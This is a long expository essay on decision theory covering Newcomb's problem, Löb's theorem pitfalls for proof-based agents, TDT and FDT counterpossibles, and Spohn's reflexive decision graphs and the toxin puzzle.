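By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, arithmetic proves S whenever it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true". So S has a proof, which the agent finds, and it takes the $5. Nothing the agent has proved is false. The conditional about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it made that choice because it had proved the conditional.

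Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a procedure that avoids this trap by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst. It takes the first option for which it can prove "if I choose this, that outcome results". Here it starts with the $10 outcome. If it could prove that it would not take the $5, it could also prove "if I take the $5, I get $10", and it would then take the $5. Consistent arithmetic cannot prove something that the procedure then makes false, so there is no proof that it would not take the $5. The procedure can prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10.

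The repair works only for the procedure's own choices. Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a program that always outputs "Low", in a setting where High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". The procedure may then choose Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

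Neither program is TDT, which works with interventions on a graph. But the example shows that the TDT rule cannot read "If my output were 'two boxes', box B would be empty" as the "if P then Q" of logic. That conditional is true whenever P is false, so it would hold for every output the agent does not give, whatever Q is.

### Treating the output as unknown

While Andy is deliberating, he does not know his output. Yudkowsky uses this to distinguish worlds that are *possibly* impossible from worlds that are *definitely* impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem states, among other things, that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third. Before anyone had proved it, mathematicians could reason coherently about a world in which it was false. Now that they have a proof, supposing the theorem false leads to a visible contradiction, from which anything follows. Yudkowsky's rule is that an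 agent should never imagine a world that she can already see is inconsistent. This rules out a world in which Andy takes both boxes while his perfect copy takes one, but it allows a world in which both of them take two boxes, as long as Andy has not yet worked out what he will do.

This is a good answer to the argument from contradiction as long as Andy remains ignorant. To derive that box B holds ten million dollars, he needs both halves of the contradiction, and he has only one.

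But an agent may know her decision in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent, Fiona, who is nearly certain that she will take one box, because anyone who understands her theory can see that it recommends this. They hold that she can still ask what would happen if her algorithm had a different output, much as we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. But mathematicians have proved that theorem, so Yudkowsky's 2010 rule forbids an agent to imagine that it is false, whereas the 2017 paper uses its falsity as a model of what Fiona should imagine. Fiona needs a way to reason about an output she knows she will not give, and uncertainty cannot provide one.

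Assigning each output a probability and conditioning on it is also not enough. If an output has probability zero, the conditional probabilities are undefined. If its probability is very small, they may reflect the strange circumstances in which it would occur. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two options and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. Conditional on taking the better option, the agent expects to need a costly reset, so the better option looks worse. Their example concerns acts, but an agent that conditions on a very unlikely output might similarly conclude that it had misread its own program. TDT avoids such inferences by intervening on the output, which requires a graph.

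### Relying on the graph

When Andy sets his output to "two boxes", he changes only the nodes that the arrows lead to, each according to its own conditional probabilities. He does not have to work out everything that follows logically from supposing that output. In his diagram, box B is either full or empty, it is empty if the output is "two boxes", and no sum of ten million dollars appears. The fourth premise of the argument from contradiction is therefore false of TDT once the agent has a diagram.

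Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT would ideally have an operation that supposes any logical sentence to be true and adjusts all other probabilities to match. With it, an agent could work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are unproved claims in number theory). They do not know how to define such an operation, so their formula takes the graph as given. They argue that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a certain predictor's forecast would differ if her algorithm had a different output, and that people often answer such questions quite well. For this reason, they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical".

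Barnett objects that if anything can be proved from a contradiction, it is unclear what limits the nodes of the graph or which facts the agent may hold fixed. For example, suppose that 678 × 987 were 669168, and that a third calculator is working out 678 × 988. We could keep the rule that 678 × 988 is 678 more than 678 × 987, in which case the calculator would show 669846, or we could give up that rule and keep the true product, 669864. The supposition must violate some rule of arithmetic, but no mathematical fact determines which one. Soares and Fallenstein ask more generally which laws of logic such a supposition violates, and how the violation affects other logical statements.

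In Andy's case the question matters little in practice, because his copy runs the same computation on the same input. It would matter if the experimenters had tested the copy with $900 in box A instead of $1,000. Andy would then have to decide whether supposing a different output for his own problem also changes the output for the copy's slightly different problem. Cutting the graph at the computation node gives a definite answer once the arrows are drawn, but it does not help him decide where to draw them.

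### The comparison with causation

CDT has unfinished foundations too. Philosophers have not agreed on an analysis of causation, but Barnett grants that nobody counts this as a fatal flaw in CDT. Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal graph treats the agent's act as a single node, although an artificial agent's act arises from many transistors, which might overheat during a long calculation. They also note that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will perform only one act, so any method of comparing acts has to make sense of acts the agent will not perform.

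This reply shows that TDT can be used before we have a complete theory of counterpossibles, but ordinary causal claims are still easier to test. Someone who doubts that the sprinkler makes the sidewalk slippery can turn it on and see, and Pearl worked out in detail how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no comparable method exists for the arrows that lead out of a computation, and they call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

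The closest we could come to an experiment on Andy's output would be to give him a different program before the experimenters copy him, then check whether box B still contains the money. But that would replace his computation rather than change its result.

### Barnett's two readings

Barnett suggests that a one-boxer should have been imagining replacing the procedure all along. The claim that "the agent's decision function could prescribe a different action" has two readings. The *de re* reading (about the thing itself) concerns the particular function the agent actually has, and that function could not prescribe a different action. The *de dicto* reading (about whatever fits the description) concerns whichever function the agent has, and it is possible, though false, that this function prescribes a different action. The slip of paper in the earlier dice example has the same two readings.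 If the slip shows a 4, the number 4 could not have been 5, but the number on the slip could have been 5 because the die could have landed differently.

On the *de dicto* reading, Andy asks what would have happened if he had had a procedure that takes both boxes. The experimenters would have copied that procedure, the copy would have taken both boxes, and box B would be empty. Each step is an ordinary causal one, and the answer agrees with TDT's.

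Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal and reject it. Suppose the agent's actual decision function is d, and she imagines using another function f. The predictor predicts d, so for the prediction to match her imagined choice, she also has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f. That again requires her to suppose that a fixed function behaves differently than it actually does.

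Whether this objection works depends on how the predictor operates. Andy's experimenters copy whatever agent is in front of them, so if he had used f, they would have copied f. So Barnett's version needs no impossible supposition in this case. The objection is stronger for agents with no causal connection. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If a member of one species had used a different procedure, the other species would still have used the original one. TDT can still link the two species' choices through a shared computation node. On Barnett's approach, the description of the case would have to include this link. Barnett does this for an agent facing her psychological twin by assuming that the two share a decision function, whichever one it is.

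Another problem is that "a different procedure" is vague. Countless procedures output two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but differ in their outputs elsewhere. Barnett accepts this and treats choosing an act as choosing among sets of procedures, where all the procedures in a set give the same output in the case at hand. The agent still has to decide what else to hold fixed, but the alternatives she compares are at least possible.

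### When two processes run the same computation

Even with a settled account of counterpossibles, a TDT agent would have to know which things in the world depend on her output. Yudkowsky's rule that two computations share a node if they provably give the same output needs a restriction. Suppose that Andy's program prints 1, meaning "one box", and that a computer elsewhere prints 1 if 7,919 is a prime number, which it is. Anyone who has worked out both results can prove that the two machines print the same digit. Read literally, the rule would give them a shared node, and Andy could then suppose that taking both boxes would make 7,919 composite.

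The agent must be able to see the match before she knows either result. This fits Yudkowsky's use of the calculators, where an observer who does not know the product can still tell that the screens will agree. It also fits his treatment of Mary and Norman, two carriers of the gum-chewing gene. Mary works out whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman works out whether Norman should. Their questions differ, but the reasoning is the same if each name is replaced by "I". Someone who has examined both people but does not yet know what either will conclude could infer Mary's decision from Norman's. Yudkowsky therefore proposes to model the two as sharing a computation.

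With this restriction, whether two processes share a node depends on what the agent can recognize. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would notice that an opponent's program is the same as her own if it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. An agent who recognizes the program as her own will draw an arrow from her output to the opponent's move, and one who doesn't will leave it out, so the two may choose differently in the same physical situation. This is tolerable if the graph represents the agent's uncertainty, as Yudkowsky intends, but the quality of TDT's advice is then limited by her ability to recognize her own reasoning elsewhere.

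The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign's meaning is reversed there, but different algorithms if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill concludes that the answer depends on how we choose to interpret the symbols, and that the same is true of whether a predictor in Newcomb's problem has run the agent's algorithm.

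This choice makes no difference to a timeless diagram, however. An observer who knows about the reversed signs can work out either display from the other, whatever she thinks the signs mean. She can draw one node for the sum and note that the foreign screen adds or drops the sign. More far-fetched interpretations, such as one on which the weather in Paris "computes" 678 × 987, do not help her in this way, because she would need to know the product already to construct them.

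Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph needs an arrow to the opponent's move from the agent's algorithm, and another from a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem worked like this, the expected payoff would be $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for the harder cases, in which a program correlates with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, or another agent relies on an imperfect model of her.

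MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a prediction from a mere statistical regularity, so a theory that treats them differently will change its advice abruptly as one gradually becomes the other. TDT can represent this gradual change by weakening the arrow. Its advice still switches once the arrow is weak enough, but at that point the two options have equal expected utility, as they do wherever a theory based on expected utility switches its advice. But TDT has no way to measure the arrow's strength. For example, a predictor samples Andy's reasoning if she asks what he thinks of dominance arguments but not if she asks for his blood type, and it is hard to say whether she samples it by asking which philosophers he admires.

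## Spohn's argument that the decision causes the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn's case for one-boxing, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), adds the agent's decision to the causal graph as a separate cause of her act. The decision can also have other effects, and he argues that the prediction is one of them in Newcomb's problem. His argument uses no computation nodes, so it doesn't require considering what would follow if a fixed computation had a different result.

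Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, when he developed his own version of CDT. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality and a rational person can't help that. Spohn accepted this answer for more than twenty years before he began to find it "self-pitying".

A repeated version of the problem added to Spohn's doubts. In his 2003 article *Dependency equilibria and the causal structure of decision and game situations*, he imagines an agent who faces the two boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day CDT recommends taking both boxes, and a predictor who understands the agent expects this and leaves box B empty. Nothing she does on the 99th day can change that, so she has no reason to take only box B then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. She ends up with $100,000,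 when a hundred days of one-boxing would have brought her $100 million. Spohn thought this absurd, and since the backward reasoning seemed sound to him, he looked for the mistake in the treatment of a single day.

### Separating the decision from the act

Decision theorists often call the variable for the agent's act a "choice" or "decision" variable. Spohn thinks this hides a distinction his argument needs. An *action node* stands for the physical act, such as picking up one box or two. A *decision node* stands for the state of mind that causes the act, including the agent's beliefs and desires and the resulting intention. He calls everything else in the graph, such as the prediction and the payoff, an occurrence.

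An ordinary decision graph leaves out the decision node. For Newcomb's problem it has two arrows:

```
act        --> payoff
prediction --> payoff
```

In this graph two-boxing is the dominant act. If there were also an arrow from the act to the prediction, everyone would agree on one-boxing, but such an arrow seems to mean that the act changes the past. Spohn calls backward causation absurd. He still defends the graph with the extra arrow because he takes it to abbreviate a larger graph in which every cause comes before its effects. The larger graph, a *reflexive decision graph*, includes the decision node, and a formal rule for removing that node produces the extra arrow.

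His argument depends on decisions having effects that do not pass through the act. We can often tell what people have decided from their faces, gestures and moods well before they act, and Spohn finds it eerie when someone's decisions show only in their actions. He keeps the same underlying picture of agency in *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript on game theory with Radzvilas and Rothfus, which treats an agent's beliefs and desires as the cause of her choice. The three also call it a fallacy to infer that two things are uncorrelated because neither causes the other.

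### The toxin puzzle

Spohn introduces his graphs with a different puzzle, in which the reward explicitly depends on a state of mind. In Kavka's original version (*The Toxin Puzzle*, 1983), an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You need not drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind once you have been paid.

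Winning the money is harder than it looks. By the afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. If you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, you do not have it, and Kavka remarks that at most you "intend to intend". The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or agreeing to forfeit your fortune to a political party you detest if you fail to drink.

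Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He regards them as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for the act itself, just as beliefs are based on evidence. A rational person has strong reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so if she sees her situation clearly, she will find it impossible, or extremely hard, to form the intention.

Spohn reduces the reward to $10,000 and the illness to a few hours, and draws two reflexive graphs. In one of them the agent decides at noon tomorrow, with the glass in front of her:

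```
scanner's reading --> reward
decision at noon  --> drinking --> sickness
```

By then the scanner has done its work. The decision has no influence on the reward, so the agent should decide not to drink. But Spohn points out that the offer was for a decision before midnight. The graph for an early decision has one more arrow:

```
decision before midnight --> scanner's reading --> reward
decision before midnight --> drinking --> sickness
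```

The decision is now a common cause of the scanner's reading and the drinking. Suppose that the agent would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness, that the scanner is right 95% of the time about either decision, and that she does what she has decided to do. Her two possible decisions then have these expected values:

Decide to drink: 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,500

Decide not to drink: 0.05 × $10,000 = $500

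She should decide to drink, and at noon she drinks. This holds even if the scanner is only moderately accurate. If it is right with probability r, deciding to drink is worth r × $10,000 − $1,000 and deciding not to drink is worth (1 − r) × $10,000, so deciding to drink is better when r is above 0.55. Wapner (2024) drops Kavka's assumption of a perfect detector and cites estimates that current lie detection is 70% to 80% accurate. At 70%, deciding to drink is worth $6,000 and deciding not to drink is worth $3,000.

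All four combinations of decision and act show where the dispute lies. With the 95% scanner, their expected values are:

| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to drink | $8,500 | $9,500 |
| Decided not to drink | −$500 | $500 |

In each row, not drinking is better by $1,000. A causal decision theorist who evaluates the act compares the outcomes in the row she is already in, so she does not drink. Spohn evaluates the decision. Each decision leads to the matching act, so he compares $8,500 for deciding to drink with $500 for deciding not to. Someone who decides to drink and then doesn't gets the most, $9,500. Nobody can plan this, for the reason Kavka gave, although it may happen to someone who sincerely meant to drink.

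Spohn sets a high standard for having decided. The agent must intend to keep to her decision until the time comes, and she must refuse to reconsider it or even entertain the thought that she might. Spohn adds in the 2003 article that if she secretly hopes her body will reject the toxin, she does not have the intention and should not get the money. But if she resolves to drink and then cannot swallow the toxin because of its taste, she did intend to drink it and should still get the money, even if the scientist could foresee that she would fail.

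Kavka could accept the arithmetic and still deny that the agent can reach the top row of the table. On his view, she can intend to drink only if something about drinking or its consequences gives her a reason to drink, and the $10,000 is not a consequence of drinking. Spohn answers that the money is a consequence of the decision, and that a rational agent who decides in time will carry it out. The calculation alone does not settle this disagreement, because it assumes that drinking follows from the decision.

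### Two graphs of Newcomb's problem

The correlation between act and prediction in Newcomb's problem needs an explanation. Spohn relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The prediction cannot cause the agent's decision, because she has no information about what the predictor foresaw. That leaves two explanations, each with its own graph.

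Ellery Eells, whose tickle defence extended EDT to such cases, supposed that some unknown earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction:

```
unknown factor --> prediction --> payoff
unknown factor --> decision --> act --> payoff
```

The factor affects the act only through the decision. By the reasoning of the tickle defence, an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about the box from her act, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more to her than one-boxing. Spohn agrees that two-boxing is rational in this graph.

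He then asks why the common cause should be something unknown, when the decision itself could play that part. This is the suggestion he describes as "shamefully simple":

```
decision --> prediction --> payoff
decision --> act --> payoff
```

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either decision, deciding to take one box has an expected value of $990,000 and deciding to take both has an expected value of $11,000, the same values as for the corresponding outputs in TDT. The agent therefore decides to take one box, and does so when she stands in front of the boxes.

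Even in this graph, the act does not influence the prediction. Once the agent has decided, she would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as in Eells's graph. One-boxing follows only if she ought to choose the best *decision* and then act on it. Spohn holds that she should do so whenever the best decision is not the decision to perform the best act, but a two-boxer can dispute this while accepting every arrow in the graph.

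Spohn argues that an agent should believe her decision caused the prediction. His argument starts from her knowledge that she is rational and maximizes expected utility. She knows much less about the predictor, but a long run of correct predictions is unlikely to be luck, and a predictor who studied, for example, the shape of people's noses would also need luck to succeed. She should therefore think that the predictor's method is connected with how people decide. Ideally, the predictor has the same theory of the agent as the agent has of herself, which is a modest assumption when philosophers discuss the theory in public. Spohn also thinks a predictor is much more likely to observe the consequences of someone's rationality than its causes, which favours his graph over Eells's.

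These considerations make his graph possible, and perhaps likely, but they do not rule out Eells's. Spohn acknowledged this in 2003, when he claimed only that an agent *may* see her situation this way, not that she should, because too little is known about how the predictor works. In his 2012 paper he concluded more strongly that causal decision theorists should one-box, although he said no more about the predictor's method.

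If Spohn's graph is right, it also changes the outcome of the hundred-day game. One-boxing is rational on the last day and, reasoning back from there, on every earlier day. An agent who took both boxes on an early day would give the predictor reason to doubt her rationality and to expect her to two-box in future.

### A desire that causes cancer

Spohn supports the comparison of the two graphs with three stories about smoking. In the true story, smoking causes lung cancer, so you should not smoke. In the story familiar from philosophy, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. This second story has the same structure as Eells's graph and the chewing-gum case, and Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone with the desire may as well smoke.

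Spohn's third story has no gene. The desire to smoke causes both smoking and, by some route that does not involve smoking, cancer. The desire has the same place in this story as the decision has in his graph of Newcomb's problem. He concludes that a rational person who knows these facts will not have the desire, and so will not smoke.

Smoking is evidence of cancer in both the gene story and the desire story, but Spohn, unlike EDT, advises against it only when the agent's own state of mind causes the harm. He counts this as causal reasoning because the advice depends on what the state of mind causes. This also lets him answer Nozick's question about why one-boxers reject the parallel with disease, since a decision can cause a prediction but not a gene.

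But the advice in the third story helps only someone who can still avoid the desire. Suppose a woman already wants to smoke, and the desire has done its damage. Refusing a cigarette now would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her, since smoking itself does no harm. Spohn asked the question about the gene for a person who has the desire, but in the third story he answers a different question, about which desires to have. Likewise, when an agent is in front of the two boxes, it may be too late for her state of mind to make a difference.

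### Whether the agent had already decided

Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem is correct only if the agent made her decision before the prediction. In the toxin puzzle this is easy to arrange, because the scientist explains the offer in advance and asks for a decision by midnight. In Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually tell it, the agent learns about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. She begins to deliberate only after the prediction is made, so it is unclear how her decision could have caused it.

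Spohn replies that this part of the story is misleading. The agent may start *deliberating* in front of the boxes but have *decided* earlier. Perhaps she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by thinking about the problem. He compares such a commitment to beliefs we hold without ever having considered them. Most people have never asked themselves whether polar bears live in the wild in Africa, yet they already believe that none do. He adds that when we reflect on what to do, we often find that we had already decided. According to Spohn, the predictor saw that the agent was consistently rational and inferred that she would be rational here as well, which did not require watching her think about boxes.

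Spohn acknowledges that it sounds strange to have decided something without ever having thought about it. He writes that this "may be the weak part" of his account, but insists that it is the only weak part and that it does not affect the toxin puzzle.

A standing commitment to one-boxing is harder to attribute to people in general than a commitment to honesty. An honest woman who finds a friend's wallet is already committed to returning it, and anyone who knows her could predict that she will. But many people have thought about Newcomb's problem and want both boxes, and Spohn notes that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed his mind several times. Spohn himself was a convinced two-boxer until late in his career. A competent predictor who examined him in 1990 would have left box B empty, however rational he was in other matters. Spohn could answer that he had not yet understood what rationality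 requires, but then rational behaviour in other situations is poor evidence of a commitment to take one box.

Another difficulty concerns what the predictor observed. If it was the agent's general rationality, that trait existed before she heard of the boxes and later led her to decide on one box. The trait would then be a common cause of the prediction and the decision, like the unknown factor in Eells's graph. The blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* draws the common cause in Newcomb's problem as the agent's *disposition* to take one box or two. Many people would agree that she has such a disposition before the prediction. Spohn needs the disposition to count as her decision, because otherwise his graph becomes Eells's, and he accepts that two-boxing is rational in that case.

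Spohn counts it because he defines having decided on an act as being in a state of beliefs and desires for which that act is optimal, whether or not one has worked this out. A decision in this sense is not a mental event that happens at a particular moment, and a person can decide without deliberating. It is less clear that someone who has never heard of the predictor has the beliefs that would make one-boxing optimal. She might have them conditionally, as views about what she would think if told the story, but this again looks more like a disposition than a decision.

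Spohn also argues in the 2003 article that the agent can choose when to decide, and that she should decide early because doing so has the higher expected utility. This is sensible advice for the toxin puzzle, since someone who hears the offer at noon can decide that day or wait until the next. But an agent in front of the boxes cannot choose whether she made a decision last week. Deciding then would have been profitable, but that is no evidence that she did. Spohn denies that the players in a related two-player problem may choose their beliefs for the sake of expected utility, and the same restriction should apply to a belief about when one decided.

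### Reconsidering in front of the boxes

Suppose the agent was committed to taking one box before the prediction. In 99 cases out of 100, that decision has already led the predictor to put the million in box B, and nothing she does now will remove it. She can still reconsider, however. Her expected payoff is $990,000 if she keeps to the decision and $991,000 if she abandons it. A two-boxer will say that only the decision she makes at the last possible moment counts.

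Spohn's response distinguishes the agent's point of view from an observer's. An observer can see that people sometimes decide the same matter twice. In an example from the 2012 paper, a woman sincerely promises to marry her fiancé and two weeks later decides, just as firmly, not to. But when she made the promise, she could not have expected to decide again, because someone who expects to decide later has not yet decided. A reflexive graph represents the situation as the agent sees it, so Spohn allows only one decision node for each act.

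In a dialogue at the end of the 2003 article, a sceptic objects that a person who has decided to drink the toxin can always decide anew and would be better off if she did. The character who speaks for Spohn answers, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't." Refusing to decide again was part of her original decision, and without it she would not have got the money. The sceptic suggests that she needs some device to hold her to it, such as a friend told to return the $10,000 if she doesn't drink. Spohn's character thinks this distorts what commitment is, because it implies that she must guard against her own rationality. She needs protection only from weakness, and how much willpower she needs varies. Resisting the song of the Sirens takes superhuman strength, so Ulysses was wise to have himself tied to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage, and leaving $1,000 on a table takes hardly any.

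This explains what an agent must think when she makes an early decision, but not whether she has a reason to keep to it later. On that question, the two sides start from different assumptions. The sceptic evaluates the act by its remaining consequences, while Spohn holds that a rational person who has settled a matter does not evaluate it again. *On the Rationalist Solution* argues that in Kavka's puzzle an intention can be rational to form without being rational to carry out. It rejects the idea that intending to drink is a promise to oneself that one must keep. Spohn doesn't appeal to such a promise, but he too needs the rationality of the decision to carry over to the act. Whether it does is a question about plans in general, not only about predictors.

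His reply has one clear advantage over the usual two-boxer's position, which holds that it is rational to acquire a disposition to one-box but irrational to act on it. An agent who accepts that position and knows what she will think in front of the boxes may be unable to form the commitment at all, as Kavka's puzzle illustrates. An agent who accepts Spohn's view doesn't face this obstacle, because she expects to keep her commitment.

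### An agent who was not committed

Spohn's argument does not support one-boxing for an agent who is still undecided after the prediction has been made. Her decision can then cause only her act, as in the graph of the toxin puzzle where the agent decides at noon. Spohn says that a late decision in that graph can only be for the dominant act. By the same reasoning, an uncommitted agent in front of the two boxes should take both. She will probably find box B empty, and it is too late for her to acquire the commitment that would have led the predictor to fill it.

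She may be unsure whether she was committed. Spohn's graphs have a fixed order in time, so they do not cover this case, but one can extend his calculation. Let t be the probability that her decision came before the prediction and influenced it with 99% reliability, and assume that otherwise the contents of box B are independent of her decision. One-boxing is then better by $980,000 × t − $1,000, which is positive if t is greater than about 1 in 980. Even a small chance of an early commitment seems to favour one-boxing, much as a small chance that the predictor models her reasoning does in TDT. But if the decision came earlier, she can no longer change it. She could use the calculation to work out which earlier decision to hope for. It is advice about what to do now only if finding out what she had decided is the same thing as deciding.

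Yudkowsky's example of Andy, whose mind the experimenters copy at 7 a.m., shows how this differs from TDT. Suppose Andy has never heard of Newcomb's problem before he starts thinking about it at 8 a.m. TDT still recommends one box, since it makes no difference that Andy runs the computation after his copy does. On Spohn's theory, the answer depends on whether Andy had decided by 7 a.m. If he had not, his state at that time is an earlier common cause of the copy's choice and his own decision, and he should take both boxes. Spohn could reply that Andy's state at 7 a.m. already fixed what he would do and therefore counts as a commitment. But the factor in Eells's graph might fix the agent's decision just as firmly, and Spohn does not count that factor as a commitment.

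## How Spohn derives one-boxing from causal decision theory

A two-boxer can accept Spohn's graph and still take both boxes, because CDT evaluates acts, not decisions. Spohn devotes most of his 2012 paper to this difficulty. He argues that an agent who applies CDT's usual rule to her acts will take one box, provided she obtains her graph by simplifying a larger one that includes her decision.

### Two principles about acts

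Ordinary decision graphs leave out the decision. Spohn thinks that CDT restricts these graphs in two ways, at least in the versions of CDT that use ordinary probabilities rather than probabilities of conditionals.

Spohn calls one restriction "no probabilities for acts". An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know how likely she is to get wet if she takes it and if she leaves it, but not how likely she is to take it. Once she intends to take it, she may believe that she will, but this belief comes from the intention and plays no part in forming it. The philosopher Isaac Levi defends the same principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

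The other restriction, that "acts are exogenous", follows from the ban on probabilities for acts. It means that acts have no causes within the model. An arrow from the weather to the umbrella would require one probability of taking it in rain and another of taking it in sunshine, and the agent isn't supposed to use either. Spohn allows that acts have causes, but thinks the agent should leave them out of the model she uses to choose. Pearl's interventions lead to the same kind of graph. An observer starts with a complete model of someone's behaviour, and when she becomes the agent herself, she cuts the arrows into the acts.

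Under the Markov condition, an act is probabilistically independent of everything it does not influence. This is why the predictor's 99% record doesn't enter CDT's calculation in Newcomb's problem.

### Plans and self-prediction

Spohn then raises two objections to his own principles, one of which concerns plans. Suppose a woman plans to take her umbrella if it rains, and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She should then think there is a 30% chance that she will take her umbrella. Her plan also makes the weather a cause of her act, so both principles seem to fail.

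The other objection is that people can predict their own behaviour. Most of us know that we will brush our teeth tonight and drive on the usual side of the road tomorrow. We explain other people's acts by their beliefs and desires, and it would be odd if we could not explain our own in the same way, since we know so much more about ourselves.

In both cases, Spohn concludes that the model needs decision nodes. A plan can make an act depend only on what the agent will know when she acts. Someone who has lost her glasses would find them fastest by looking in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but she cannot follow that plan because she does not know where they are. She will always know her own state of mind, so a workable plan makes the act depend on that state, and on anything else, such as the weather, only through it. The same node explains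 self-prediction, because she predicts a rational act by predicting the beliefs and desires that will lead to it.

### Reflexive decision models

In a reflexive decision graph, every action node has exactly one parent, which is a decision node, and every decision node has an arrow to at least one action node. A decision node may also have causes of its own and effects other than acts. A *reflexive decision model* adds utilities and a probability for every variable in the graph, including the agent's acts and decisions, so it breaks both principles.

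Spohn also requires the agent to be certain, at the moment of decision, of the beliefs, desires and intention that make up her decision situation. If D is her first decision node, then P(D = d) = 1 for one of its values, d. Eells had already used this *self-knowledge condition* in his defence of EDT. The agent may not have foreseen d, and she may later forget it.

The condition is puzzling because d and the reflexive model as a whole are both supposed to be the agent's present view of her problem, yet d is only one value of one node in that model. Spohn answers that two models can represent the same situation if one is a simplification of the other. He therefore requires d to match the model that remains when D is removed from the reflexive one. The procedure for removing D is the *truncated reduction*.

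### What happens when a variable is removed

Removing a variable from a causal graph can require new arrows. In the sidewalk example, the season influences rain, and rain makes the sidewalk wet. Without the rain node, the graph needs an arrow from the season to the sidewalk. If one removes the season instead, rain and sprinkler use are still correlated, but the graph no longer includes their common cause. The Markov condition then requires an arrow between them, although neither influences the other.

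An arrow in a reduced graph can thus represent a direct influence, an influence through a missing variable, or a missing common cause. Spohn shows that the remaining probabilities fit a graph constructed this way, though the graph may contain more arrows than are needed to fit them. In his view, every graph anyone draws is a reduction of a larger one, so an arrow always represents causal relations relative to the variables included.

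When he removes a common cause from an ordinary causal graph, he draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. He makes an exception for the agent's decision. If an act and some other event are both effects of the decision, the new arrow always runs from the act to the other event, even if the other event came first. The full procedure for a decision node is as follows:

1. Delete the decision node, but keep every arrow that does not begin or end there.
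2. Draw arrows from the causes of the decision to all of its effects.
3. Draw arrows from the acts that the decision causes to its other effects.
4. Cut all arrows into those acts.

### The reduction of Newcomb's problem

In Spohn's reflexive graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision causes both the prediction and the act, which together determine the payoff. Deleting the decision leaves the arrows from the prediction and the act to the payoff. The decision has no causes in this graph, so the second step adds nothing. The third step adds an arrow from the act to the prediction. No arrow leads into the act, so there is nothing to cut. The result is an ordinary decision graph:

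```
act --> prediction --> payoff
act --> payoff
```

The agent now has no probabilities for her acts, and her acts have no causes in the model, so both principles hold again. She also needs the probability of each prediction given each act. If her acts always follow her decisions and the predictor is right 99% of the time about either decision, these probabilities are 99% and 1%. CDT's usual rule then gives:

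U(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

U(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The agent takes one box. In the toxin puzzle, the same procedure adds an arrow from drinking to the scanner's earlier reading, so the agent drinks the toxin.

The procedure gives a different result for Eells's graph, in which an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision. Deleting the decision creates an arrow from the factor to the act, and the last step cuts it. The act then has no connection with the prediction, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Spohn therefore keeps a correlation between the act and an earlier event only if it comes from the decision, whereas EDT simply conditions on the act.

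Suppose instead that a general trait, such as the agent's rationality, causes her decision, and the decision causes the prediction. The reduction cuts the arrow from the trait to the act but keeps the one from the act to the prediction, so she takes one box. If the predictor responds to the trait itself rather than to the decision, she takes both boxes.

### Why the arrow does not run back in time

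In the reduced graph, the arrow from the act to the prediction points backward in time. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it shows that the same decision caused both events. According to the reflexive graph, if a stranger seized the agent's hand at the last moment and made her take both boxes, the prediction would stay the same. The reduced graph is suitable only when the agent's act comes from her own decision.

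This removes the backward causation, but the direction of the arrow still needs a justification. If the arrow followed the order of events, it would run from the prediction to the act, the last step would cut it, and the agent would take both boxes.

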